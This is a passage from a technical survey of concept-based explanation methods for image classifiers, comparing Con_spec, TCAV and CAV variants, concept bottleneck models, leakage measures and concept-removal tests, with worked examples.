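The 0-or-1 score also discards the size of the effect. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a magnitude score, the average of S over the images that the network assigns to the class. With a linear head, this average is A(k) · v. The magnitude score could rank RIVAL10's 18 concepts by their effect on the truck score, whereas the ordinary TCAV score could only sort them into two groups.

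### The two methods side by side

| | Con_spec with CLIP and an alignment map | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels needed | No image labels for the concepts or the map, only captions | Example images for each concept, plus images of the class |
| Layer | The layer where the encoder ends, with a map fitted for it | Any layer, with a new CAV for each |
| Subject of the claim | Which concept is stronger when the classifier predicts a class | Whether the class score rises along a concept's direction |
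| Scope of the claim | A stated set of images or region of embeddings | Small changes to the activations of the tested images |
| Type of guarantee | A proof over the region, or a rate on test images | A significance test over repeated random sets |
| Typical failures | Poor map or caption, concept scores on different scales, unrealistic corners of the box, vacuous truth | Unstable sign near zero, disagreement between layers, entangled concepts, tampered example images |

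The methods also select images differently. Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score from images whose true label is the class, while a specification with predict(truck) on the left covers every image the classifier labels "truck", even if that label is wrong.

### A score that more data may not settle

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV depends on which random images the user draws and on chance in training the linear classifier. They prove that for common types of CAV the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *α-TCAV* and show that a TCAV score may stay unstable even when its CAV has stabilized.

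They model the derivative S for one image as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The chance that S is positive is then Φ(√N·μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ/σ is 0.1, this chance is 84 per cent with N = 100 images and 98 per cent with N = 400. If μ is 0, so that the concept has no effect, more images bring S closer to zero, but the chance that it is positive stays at 50 per cent.

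The problem is worse with a linear head, because S is the same for all images of a class. Using hundreds of test images therefore doesn't average out the randomness in the sign of S, and the TCAV score of a neutral concept jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run.

The t-test of Kim and colleagues offers some protection, since a neutral concept should average about 0.5 over 500 runs. But with so many runs, even a small effect can be significant. If 56 per cent of the runs give a score of 1 and the rest give 0, the average is 2.7 standard errors above 0.5, which is significant even if the usual 5 per cent threshold is halved to correct for multiple tests. The test also varies only the random images, so it doesn't show whether thirty different photographs of stripes would give the same result.

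Schnoor and colleagues replace the count of positive values with a smooth function. They recommend training one CAV on all the available images, dividing each S by its standard deviation, applying the standard normal distribution function Φ to each result, and averaging. A value half a standard deviation above zero then contributes 0.69 instead of 1, and a value of zero contributes 0.5. Under their normal model, and with no prior preference for either sign, Φ gives the probability that the concept's true effect on that image's score is positive.

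This is a sensible way to handle unstable signs, but it doesn't measure importance, because with enough images the probability approaches 1 for any positive effect, however small.

### Layers that disagree

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines how TCAV scores vary across layers. It uses Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which the researchers control how concepts relate to classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

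For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The network had encoded the shapes in both layers, since linear classifiers recognised them with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer tested, while results from earlier layers suggested that the classes were insensitive to them.

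Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such disagreements are by giving each pair of a concept and a class a consistency score. This score is 1 if all layers agree on whether the TCAV score is above or below that of random CAVs, and 0 if they split evenly. In Elements, 23 per cent of the pairs scored 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In ImageNet, 14 per cent did. Most pairs were therefore fairly consistent, but someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether a given pair is.

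Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly with an added function that repeats along the CAV. Ordinary nonlinear layers are unlikely to have this form. They recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

### Concepts that travel together

A CAV may represent more than the concept it is named after. In one version of the Elements dataset, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably doesn't use colour.

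That argument seems incomplete. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise its score a little. Relying on red would even be reasonable in this dataset, since red guarantees a triangle. Testing the network on striped red squares, which the training data excluded, would help separate the two explanations.

Concepts that exclude each other are also linked. Each shape in Elements has one colour, and the CAV for "red" partly pointed away from "blue" and "green".

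The choice of negative images also affects what a CAV means. For a network that detects melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features on 70 images each. With random skin images as negatives, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. A TCAV score for a clinical feature would be hard to interpret at either level of accuracy. For incidental concepts, such as a ruler in the picture, the classifiers were 80 to 90 per cent accurate.

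### A direction for reading and a direction for moving

Even an accurate CAV can give the wrong sign. Suppose w₁ is the amount of wheels plus the amount of asphalt, and w₂ is the amount of asphalt alone. A linear classifier that detects wheels must subtract the asphalt, so its CAV is (1, −1). But adding wheels to a picture changes only w₁, which moves the activation along (1, 0). If the truck score is w₁ + 2w₂, then

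along (1, −1): S = 1 − 2 = −1

along (1, 0): S = 1

By the ordinary method, the TCAV score for wheels is 0, although adding wheels to any picture raises the truck score.

The difference between the average activations of the concept images and the other images gives the direction (1, 0), as long as asphalt is equally common in both sets. This version, called a PatternCAV, suits TCAV better in this example because TCAV needs the direction in which the concept changes the activation. It would be a poor choice for a strength predicate, which needs the direction that detects the concept, because a picture of bare asphalt has the same value along (1, 0) as a picture of wheels without asphalt.

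FastCAV, which Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, propose mainly to save computing time, also uses averages. It subtracts the average of all activations from the average of the concept activations:

v ∝ mean(concept) − mean(concept and random)

This differs from a PatternCAV only in length. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that it also matches the usual linear classifier under strong assumptions, including normally distributed activations that spread equally in all directions. The asphalt example violates the assumption of equal spread because w₁ and w₂ vary together.

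In tests on networks trained on ImageNet, FastCAV was up to 63.6 times faster than a linear support vector machine, the usual classifier. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it took 1.1 seconds per CAV instead of 50.5, with nearly equal accuracy (0.82 and 0.81). The two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, or an angle of about 35 degrees. That is close for such large spaces, but the two could still give different signs when the effect is weak.

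FastCAVs were also more stable across different random sets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 for ViT-B/16, compared with 0.41 for the support vector machine. Some of this stability comes from the method itself, because the concept images stay the same and only the overall average changes. Stability alone doesn't show that the direction is right, and Schmalwasser and colleagues leave entanglement and consistency between layers to future work. The speed matters most in layers with a hundred thousand numbers or more. For ResNet18's embedding of 512 numbers, an ordinary linear classifier should already be fast.

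### Which weaknesses do text directions share?

Captions can supply CAVs as well as strength predicates. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite work by Moayeri and colleagues and a method called LG-CAV (2024), both of which use an image-text model instead of example images. With an affine alignment map, the text-derived CAV for wheels is Mᵀu(wheels). The sign of its dot product with the truck weights shows whether the truck score rises along that direction. For ResNet18, this would take one dot product per concept and class, and would complement a proof of "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears". However, Mᵀu(wheels) is a direction for detecting wheels, so the sign could mislead, as in the asphalt example.

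Unlike TCAV's concept vectors, text directions need no random images, so two people with the same captions and the same map get the same predicates. The map does depend on the photographs used to fit it. Refitting it on different halves of the training set would show how many predicates change.

A strength predicate switches from false to true at zero, and the count in a TCAV score uses the same cutoff. If wheels and ears are nearly equal in strength, a slightly different map can reverse the result. In a proof, the violation measure helps because a largest violation just below zero indicates a fragile result.

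A map from an earlier layer can rank concepts differently from a map at the classifier's embedding. But these maps are all fitted to the same target, CLIP's embedding of the image, so they should agree more than separately trained CAVs do. If the alignment were faithful, they would agree exactly. The two maps that Hu and colleagues fitted for ResNet18 could be compared directly.

Mangal and colleagues avoid learned concept directions because these require annotated images and can be entangled. They argue that comparing concepts with each other avoids entanglement, but this is only partly true. Subtracting one text vector from another removes what the captions have in common, but the difference between "wheels" and "ears" may still be largely a difference between vehicles and animals. A similarity matrix like the one Nicolson and colleagues use for CAVs could help detect this. If the difference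 vector for "wheels" and "ears" has a high cosine similarity with the one for "truck" and "cat", the predicate may mostly reflect the class.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents adversarial attacks on concept-based explanation tools, and its title describes the kind of result an attacker might want. A CAV is computed from example images, so anyone who can alter those images can influence it. A caption is harder to alter unnoticed because a person can read it. But an attacker could also target the photographs used to fit the alignment map, and attacks on the classifier's input affect both methods. Hu and colleagues found that such attacks changed many strength predicates. Kim and colleagues found that TCAV scores for images altered to be classified as zebras were distributed differently from those for real zebras, and suggested using this difference to flag attacks.

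### Could CAVs supply the concept strengths?

Con_spec allows any function from images to numbers as the concept representation map, so the map can be based on a CAV. Kim and colleagues used CAVs in a similar way when they sorted photographs by the cosine similarity between each photograph's activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The connection is even closer in the work of Dankworth and colleagues, who train the linear probes for their rules in the same way as CAVs.

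Suppose v is the CAV for wheels at the embedding, scaled to length 1, and b is the constant of its linear classifier. A natural strength is

strength(wheels) = w · v + b

The strength of the wheels concept is the distance of the embedding from the boundary, positive on the side of the wheels images. It depends on the image only through the embedding, so the reduction from images to embeddings still works. Comparing two strengths gives a linear inequality, so the search for a counterexample remains a linear program. This definition uses neither CLIP nor an alignment map, which removes two possible sources of error.

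CAVs would also make it easier to set a threshold for a single concept, since the condition stays linear. Zero is a meaningful threshold, because it is where the linear classifier switches from "no wheels" to "wheels". Using the artificial concept "bar" again, this time with a strength of 0 in every image, one can write

predict(truck) implies wheels > bar

A specification can require the linear classifier to detect wheels whenever the network predicts "truck", without any comparison with ears. Comparing two concepts is harder to justify because their classifiers have separate scales. If an image is 2 units from the boundary for wheels and 1 unit from the boundary for ears, that doesn't mean wheels are more strongly present.

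Relative CAVs would not work as a concept representation map, because the map must give each concept a single number, and single numbers cannot represent the circular rankings that relative CAVs can produce.

Training a CAV mainly requires labelled images, which RIVAL10 already has for all 18 concepts. The labels would also allow a careful choice of negatives. A wheels CAV trained against random photographs could learn to detect vehicles, whereas one trained on trucks with and without visible wheels would have to learn something more specific. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, and RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training photographs of trucks, so it would be enough if 3 per cent of them showed no wheels. Someone would have to check those photographs by hand, because the annotators sometimes missed visible attributes.

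## How do they relate to concept bottleneck models?

Con_spec and TCAV both examine a network that learned its classes without concept labels. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Its first stage predicts named concepts from the image, and its second stage computes the class from those predictions alone:

concepts = g(image)

class scores = f(concepts)

The design is older than deep learning's success with images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, where they turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept. They compare three ways to train the two stages:

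1. **Independent.** The first stage learns to predict the concepts from images. The second learns to predict the class from the true concept labels, although in use it receives predicted ones.
2. **Sequential.** The first stage learns in the same way, and the second then learns from the first stage's predictions.
3. **Joint.** Both stages learn together by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

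### Correcting a concept

Because the class depends only on the concept scores, a person can correct a wrong score and let the second stage recompute the class. Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists had graded from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis. The ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Without corrections, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades for the three bottleneck models and 0.44 for a standard network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. The corrections came from the recorded labels, so no radiologist took part in the test.

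Independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected, presumably because its second stage had learned from the true concept values. In a joint model with a small λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

### Bottlenecks made from CAVs and captions

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for the training images. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) avoids most of this labelling by starting from a trained network. The method projects the network's embedding onto a fixed set of concept directions, which can be CAVs, and trains only a small classifier on the projections.

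The directions can also come from captions. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the score that CLIP-based versions use, which is the length of the image embedding's projection onto a caption vector:

z · u(wheels) = ‖z‖ × cos(z, wheels)

Since ‖z‖ is the same for every concept in an image, these scores rank the concepts in the same order as the cosines that Mangal and colleagues use. If the captions are also the same, every strength predicate has the same truth value under both scores.

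*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses CLIP as a teacher for another network. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the language model GPT-3 first lists suitable concepts for the classes. CLIP then scores every training image for every concept, and a linear layer on the network's features learns to reproduce each concept's pattern of scores. Unlike the alignment map, this layer is fitted to each concept directly. However, it is trained to produce outputs that rise and fall with CLIP's scores, whatever the scale of those outputs, so the outputs for wheels and ears would need a common scale before they could be compared.

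### What the class is computed from

ResNet18's head and the alignment map make separate calculations from the same embedding. The classifier doesn't use the concept strengths, so changing the strength for wheels would not change the prediction. A Con_spec specification states that the two calculations agree in some respect, which may or may not be true.

The first stage of a concept bottleneck model computes concept scores, and the second predicts the class from those scores alone. This makes rules about concepts and classes much easier to check, although a sensible rule can still fail if the second stage combines the scores badly. The concept layer can serve as the concept representation map, rep. If we treat the first stage as the encoder and the second as the head, the reduction from images to embeddings applies without an alignment map. A rule about concepts and classes then becomes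 a constraint on the second stage.

Choosing the box also becomes easier. If the concept scores are probabilities, they always lie between 0 and 1, so a proof over the box of all such scores covers every possible image. For ResNet18, a proof with so large a scope would have been infeasible.

### A rule on three concepts

Suppose a model scores three concepts, wheels (w), metallic (m) and ears (e), each between 0 and 1, and its second stage is linear:

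score(truck) = 2w + m

score(cat) = 3e

The rule "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" fails at w = 0, m = 1 and e = 0.3. The truck score there is 1 and the cat score is 0.9, so the model predicts "truck" even though ears score higher than wheels. The violation measure is 1/3, reached at w = 0, m = 1 and e = 1/3.

Now subtract 1.2 from the truck score. In any counterexample e would be at least w, so the cat score would be at least 3w, and

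score(truck) − score(cat) ≤ (2w + m − 1.2) − 3w = m − w − 1.2 ≤ −0.2

The model therefore never predicts "truck" when ears are at least as strong as wheels, and this rule holds for every possible image, including one of a metal bucket (w = 0, m = 1, e = 0). The model now labels the bucket "cat" because "cat" scores 0 and "truck" scores −0.2.

The proof also allows the model to predict "truck" when it gives wheels a low probability. At w = 0.2, m = 1 and e = 0, the probability of wheels is only 20 per cent, but the model predicts "truck" because the truck score is 0.2 and the cat score is 0. A stricter rule, "predict(truck) implies wheels > bar", where "bar" has a constant strength of 0.5, therefore fails.

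Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage leaves only eight combinations to check. The model predicts "truck" for two of them, wheels alone and wheels with metal, so both rules hold. Rounded scores are called hard concepts, and unrounded ones soft concepts.

Real second stages are larger but still manageable. Koh and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts and a linear second stage. If its concept scores are probabilities, a strength predicate for one species requires solving a linear program with 112 unknowns and 199 class constraints.

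### Published work on verifying bottlenecks

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) replaces the second stage with a memory of learned logical rules. In each rule, each concept must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant. A neural network selects which rule to apply to an image. To verify a property before deployment, one writes the rules as a single logical formula and gives it to a standard model checker. The formula includes a variable for each rule that records whether the network selected it. For example, if the rules for "truck" are "wheels" and "wheels and not ears", then "truck implies wheels" holds whichever rule the network selects.

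*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends this to models that also predict some concepts from others. One can then verify that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon".

These proofs start from the predicted concepts. They would hold just as well if the first stage predicted "black wings" for every white bird.

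### When a score says more than its name

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept itself. Suppose a joint model has to tell trucks from cars. All of them have wheels, but the first stage gives wheels a score of 0.95 in trucks and 0.75 in cars. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model's accuracy on "wheels" is perfect. If the second stage predicts "truck" whenever the score exceeds 0.85, its accuracy on the classes is perfect too. As long as the score for ears stays below 0.85, the specification "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" also holds. Yet the score labelled "wheels" is a score for being a truck. If a person confirms that a car has wheels by setting its wheels score to 1, the prediction changes to "truck".

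Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept, while the joint models' error was 0.44 to 0.50. A single concept can't predict the grade that well, so the joint models must have put other information about the grade into the concept's score. Independent models did about as well as the predictor.

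The first stage can leak information even when it is trained separately from the second, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a first stage to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were the same for every image. A second stage that received only the two soft scores still learned to tell odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary for fours, and this distance differs between, for example, a 9 and a 0.

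Caption-based scores are also soft. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) expect label-free bottlenecks to leak as sequential ones do, because the geometry of the image and text embeddings may carry information about the class. Con_spec takes its strengths from the same geometry, so its strength predicates can also pick up class information.

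### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

CTL = max(0, (I(score; class) − I(true concept; class)) / H(class))

where H is the total uncertainty about the class. In the example with trucks and cars, suppose the two classes are equally common, so that H is 1 bit. The true concept is always "has wheels" and gives no information about the class, while the score settles it completely. CTL is then (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A second score, for interconcept leakage (ICL), measures in a similar way what two concept scores reveal about each other.

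A model can have severe leakage even when its accuracy is perfect. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models that differed only in λ, and both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and on the classes. When all predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 performed as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, while the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points lower. Both leakage scores detected the difference. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the damage done by corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is useful as a warning of damage but doesn't predict its size precisely.

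Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage when they removed relevant concepts (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when a linear second stage had to learn a nonlinear relation (in 7 of 9). The second finding complicates verification. A linear second stage makes rules easy to prove, but if the true relation isn't linear, the concept scores tend to encode the part of it that the second stage can't represent.

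A leakage score near zero isn't always reassuring either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM), with a vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, with a probability distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM, an energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

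ECBM does best, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Each design was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the concept directions with random ones to test whether a post-hoc model's accuracy is evidence of the quality of its concepts. Algebra shows that it isn't when a 512-number embedding is projected onto 512 directions. Even if the directions are random, the projection almost certainly loses no information, so a linear second stage can reproduce any linear head exactly, however meaningless the "concepts" are. With only 18 directions, as for RIVAL10's concepts, much less information would get through.

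### Rounding, and the case for some leakage

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which round each score to 0 or 1, so 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50 per cent with hard ones, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data, so rounding does not fully solve the problem.

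Removing leakage also lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several kinds of second stage on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough, the list is missing concepts needed for the task, and the task isn't suited to a bottleneck unless developers add them.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects to this advice in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that incomplete concept lists are normal in practice, so some leakage is necessary. He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independent model classified 47.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. A model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers in its bottleneck reached 73.3 per cent and predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model. It also responded well to corrections, because training penalised it for predicting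 the wrong class when all 22 concepts were set to their true values.

This argument is strong for someone who wants accurate predictions that a person can correct, but weaker for someone who wants to prove rules. The 500 numbers are a side channel, a route from the image to the class that bypasses the named concepts. If a side channel adds r to the truck score in the three-concept example, the bound on the margin becomes −0.2 + r, so the rule is certain to hold only if r never exceeds 0.2. A proof would need limits on the side channel, and those have to come from the data, like the boxes for ResNet18.

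Side channels, which carry information directly from image to class, also complicate corrections. Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel may carry information about the same concept that a person has just corrected. The hybrid version in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* fits the side channel last, with the rest of the model fixed, so a developer can switch the side channel off and see how much accuracy comes from the named concepts.

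### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

A concept score can be accurate on test images and still depend on the wrong pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps on the bird models and found that the "wing pattern" score depended on the entire bird. With three saliency methods, they found no dependence of the "leg colour" score on the legs. They caution that these methods may not suit bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a model can predict the length of a bird's bill even when the bill isn't visible.

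The labels probably explain much of this. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. If every crow is labelled black-winged, a model can predict black wings just by recognising a crow. On chest X-rays, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that with such class-level labels, the predictions for all concepts depended on much the same pixels. When each image had its own labels, the predictions depended on distinctly different pixels, though not always the right ones.

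Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images and the joint bottleneck model 48.2 per cent. Concepts help because several species share each one, so a concept appears against many backgrounds. But the bottleneck model's error rate is still very high, which shows that predicting concepts such as wing colour first did not stop it from using the background.

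In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tie each concept to a visible region of a medical image. They use "verifiable" to mean that a person can inspect the evidence for a concept, not that a program has proved anything.

### Choosing between them

A specification is the natural choice for a network that is already in use and must stay unchanged. A post-hoc bottleneck would replace the network's head, and proving a rule for the new classifier would not prove it for the old one. The concept outputs that Dankworth and Schwalbe attach to a frozen network are closer to a specification than to a bottleneck, because the predicted class still doesn't depend on them.

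For a new network, the choice of method depends largely on which labels are available. An ordinary bottleneck needs concept labels throughout its training set, preferably for each image, but it tends to predict concepts better than linear probes on a standard network do. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured concept errors of 3 per cent for the bottlenecks and 9 per cent for the probes. If only captions are available, the options are a label-free bottleneck and Con_spec, and CLIP's mistakes affect both.

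The loss of accuracy varies with the task. There was none on the knee X-rays. On the birds, the standard network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the images, the joint bottleneck 19.9 per cent, the sequential one 24.3 per cent, and the independent one, which is the least prone to leakage, 24.0 per cent. A specification does not reduce accuracy because it leaves the network unchanged.

Only a bottleneck lets a person correct a concept and get a new prediction, but developers need to test whether corrections help. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that corrections increased the average error of models trained sequentially or jointly on SkinCon, a collection of skin images. Knee grading suits a bottleneck because radiologists already base the grade on the listed concepts and can check each one. For such a task, a developer could train the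 two stages independently, round the concept scores, and prove that the second stage follows the required rules.

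## Does a satisfied specification show that the classifier uses the concept?

Mangal and colleagues argue that a classifier that satisfies "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons. They treat having few violations as a sign of the same thing. But a reason for a decision normally makes a difference to it, and the formula doesn't require wheels to make a difference to the prediction.

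### The case for "right reasons"

A proof over a region does show something about what affects the prediction. Suppose the classifier labels an embedding in the region "truck", and the embedding moves in a straight line to another point in the region, where ears are as strong as wheels. The proof rules out "truck" at that point, so the class must change by the time the embedding gets there. The prediction therefore depends on something that changes along the line, and if only wheels and ears change, it depends on them.

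The alignment map and the head also work from the same embedding, so if the map can detect wheels from it, the head could in principle use that information too.

The argument fails if the region contains no point where ears catch up with wheels.

### A classifier that depends only on the road

Add a third coordinate, w₃ for "road", to the earlier example with a truck and a cat. Wheels > ears is still true exactly when w₁ > w₂, but the scores are now

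score(truck) = w₃

score(cat) = 0.5

Let w₁ lie between 0.7 and 1, w₂ between 0 and 0.6, and w₃ between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts "truck" whenever w₃ exceeds 0.5, and its truck score doesn't depend on wheels. The specification still holds everywhere in this box because w₁ is always greater than w₂.

Every classifier satisfies the specification over this box, even one that labels everything "truck". An implication is as uninformative when its right side is always true as when its left side is never true. Con_spec can express a test for this problem as the specification "wheels > ears" on its own, over the same scope. If that holds, the original specification holds whatever the classifier predicts. The problem is especially likely in small boxes, where proofs are also most likely to succeed.

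Suppose we widen the box so that all three coordinates run from 0 to 1. At (0.2, 0.8, 0.9), the classifier predicts "truck" even though ears score higher than wheels, so the specification correctly fails.

A wider box doesn't always solve the problem, though. Suppose the scope is a set of photographs in which wheels outrank ears exactly when w₃ exceeds 0.5. Compare the road classifier with a second classifier that has the same encoder but the truck score w₁ − w₂ + 0.5. Only the second uses wheels, but both predict the same class for every photograph. The truth of a Con_spec formula depends only on the predicted class and the concept strengths, which are identical for the two classifiers. Every Con_spec formula therefore has the same truth value for both over this scope, however many concepts it mentions.

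To distinguish them, the formula would have to apply "predict" to a second input, a copy of the image without wheels:

predict(x, truck) implies not predict(remove(x, wheels), truck)

If "remove" sets w₁ to 0 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged, the road classifier violates this formula on every photograph it labels "truck", while the second classifier satisfies it. Con_spec can't express the formula because its semantics evaluate every part of a formula on a single image.

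### Concepts that a network encodes but doesn't use

Something similar happens in real networks. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted an artificial microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0 to 90 per cent. The network trained without the lens can't have learned to rely on it.

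They then tested this clean network on nine sets of images, across which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance a linear probe assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12 per cent of the total for all concepts and classes. This is probably because a probe can predict the lens from the network's encoding of melanoma if the two usually occur together.

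Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, instead measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. It attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers of the clean network to the lens. Across the ten networks, the lens's share of the variation in the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. ICON assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor, which worked well here but could be wrong elsewhere.

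ResNet18 may also encode wheels without using them to classify images. Its encoder learned to distinguish "car wheel" from other ImageNet classes, but the new head for RIVAL10 may not use that information.

### Changing the concept in the image

The direct way to test use is to change the concept and see whether the prediction changes. The causal concept effect is the average difference this makes to a class score:

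effect = average of [score(truck) with wheels − score(truck) without wheels]

The two scores must come from images that differ only in the wheels and whatever the wheels themselves affect. Such images are easy to produce with a program that draws them. Rane and colleagues used one to measure how changing each attribute affected the layers of 90 small networks, then compared these effects with estimates from methods that don't change the images. Even the best estimates were not accurate enough to replace changing the images. In the layer before the output, the most accurate method, ICON, had an error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement), and the best of the seven other methods had an error of 0.39.

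When the inputs are photographs, an image generator has to make the edit. Mozumder and colleagues started from 100 images on which a network met its requirement, and edited each image ten times per feature. Changing the colour of the vehicle in front to green caused the 39.7 per cent failure rate reported earlier for the driving network, but replacing the whole background caused no violations of the same requirement. This suggests that the vehicle's appearance matters, and that the failures aren't just a side effect of using a generator.

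The test assumes that the generator changes only the named feature, which is harder to do for wheels than for colour. A truck without wheels could be on blocks, hovering above the road or hidden behind a wall, and the network might react to the blocks or the wall instead of the missing wheels.

One can also search in the opposite direction, for the smallest change to an image that would alter its class. The changed image is called a counterfactual. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator with a built-in concept bottleneck that lets users switch concepts on and off. Because the classifier is part of the generator, the images presumably explain that classifier, not an existing one such as ResNet18.

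### Removing the concept from the embedding

Canizales and colleagues remove concepts without generating images. They convert a classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, remove the concepts there, convert the result back and run the classifier's head on it. If removing a set of concepts changes the predicted class, and removing any smaller part of the set doesn't, they call the set a contrastive explanation.

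They compared three ways to remove a concept:

- Orthogonal removal sets the embedding's dot product with the concept vector to zero and keeps its dot products with all the other concept vectors.
- SpLiCE rewrites the embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted one.
- LEACE learns a transformation from labelled examples that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

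For photographs that ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, one search procedure found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per photograph with orthogonal removal, 56 with SpLiCE and 167 with LEACE. The searches were not exhaustive, which may explain part of the gap, but the removal method evidently matters a great deal. For VGG19, SpLiCE often changed the predicted class even when it removed nothing, so Canizales and colleagues did not use it for that network.

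"Removal" can also be a misleading name. The method first subtracts the mean embedding, so a strength of zero corresponds roughly to an average amount of the concept rather than to its absence. In one of the paper's explanations for photographs of ships, "countryside" has a negative strength. Removing it raises the strength to zero, which makes the embedding more like countryside.

Some of the explanations are hard to take literally. For CLIP on satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the five explanations that applied to the most images. CLIP is unlikely to use the concept of a fairy to recognise crops, so the vector for "fairy" probably overlaps with something that does affect the classification.

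### Why correlated concepts make removal ambiguous

Concepts that often occur together tend to have similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie", which often appear together in photographs of men.

Suppose wheels has the direction (1, 0) and road has (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a truck has the embedding (1, 0.5), so its dot product is 1 with wheels and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 with road. The classifier predicts "truck" if the dot product with road exceeds 0.5. There are at least two ways to remove the wheels:

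| Method | New embedding | Wheels | Road | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the part along the wheels direction | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | Not truck |
| Set wheels to 0 and keep road at 1 | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 | Truck |

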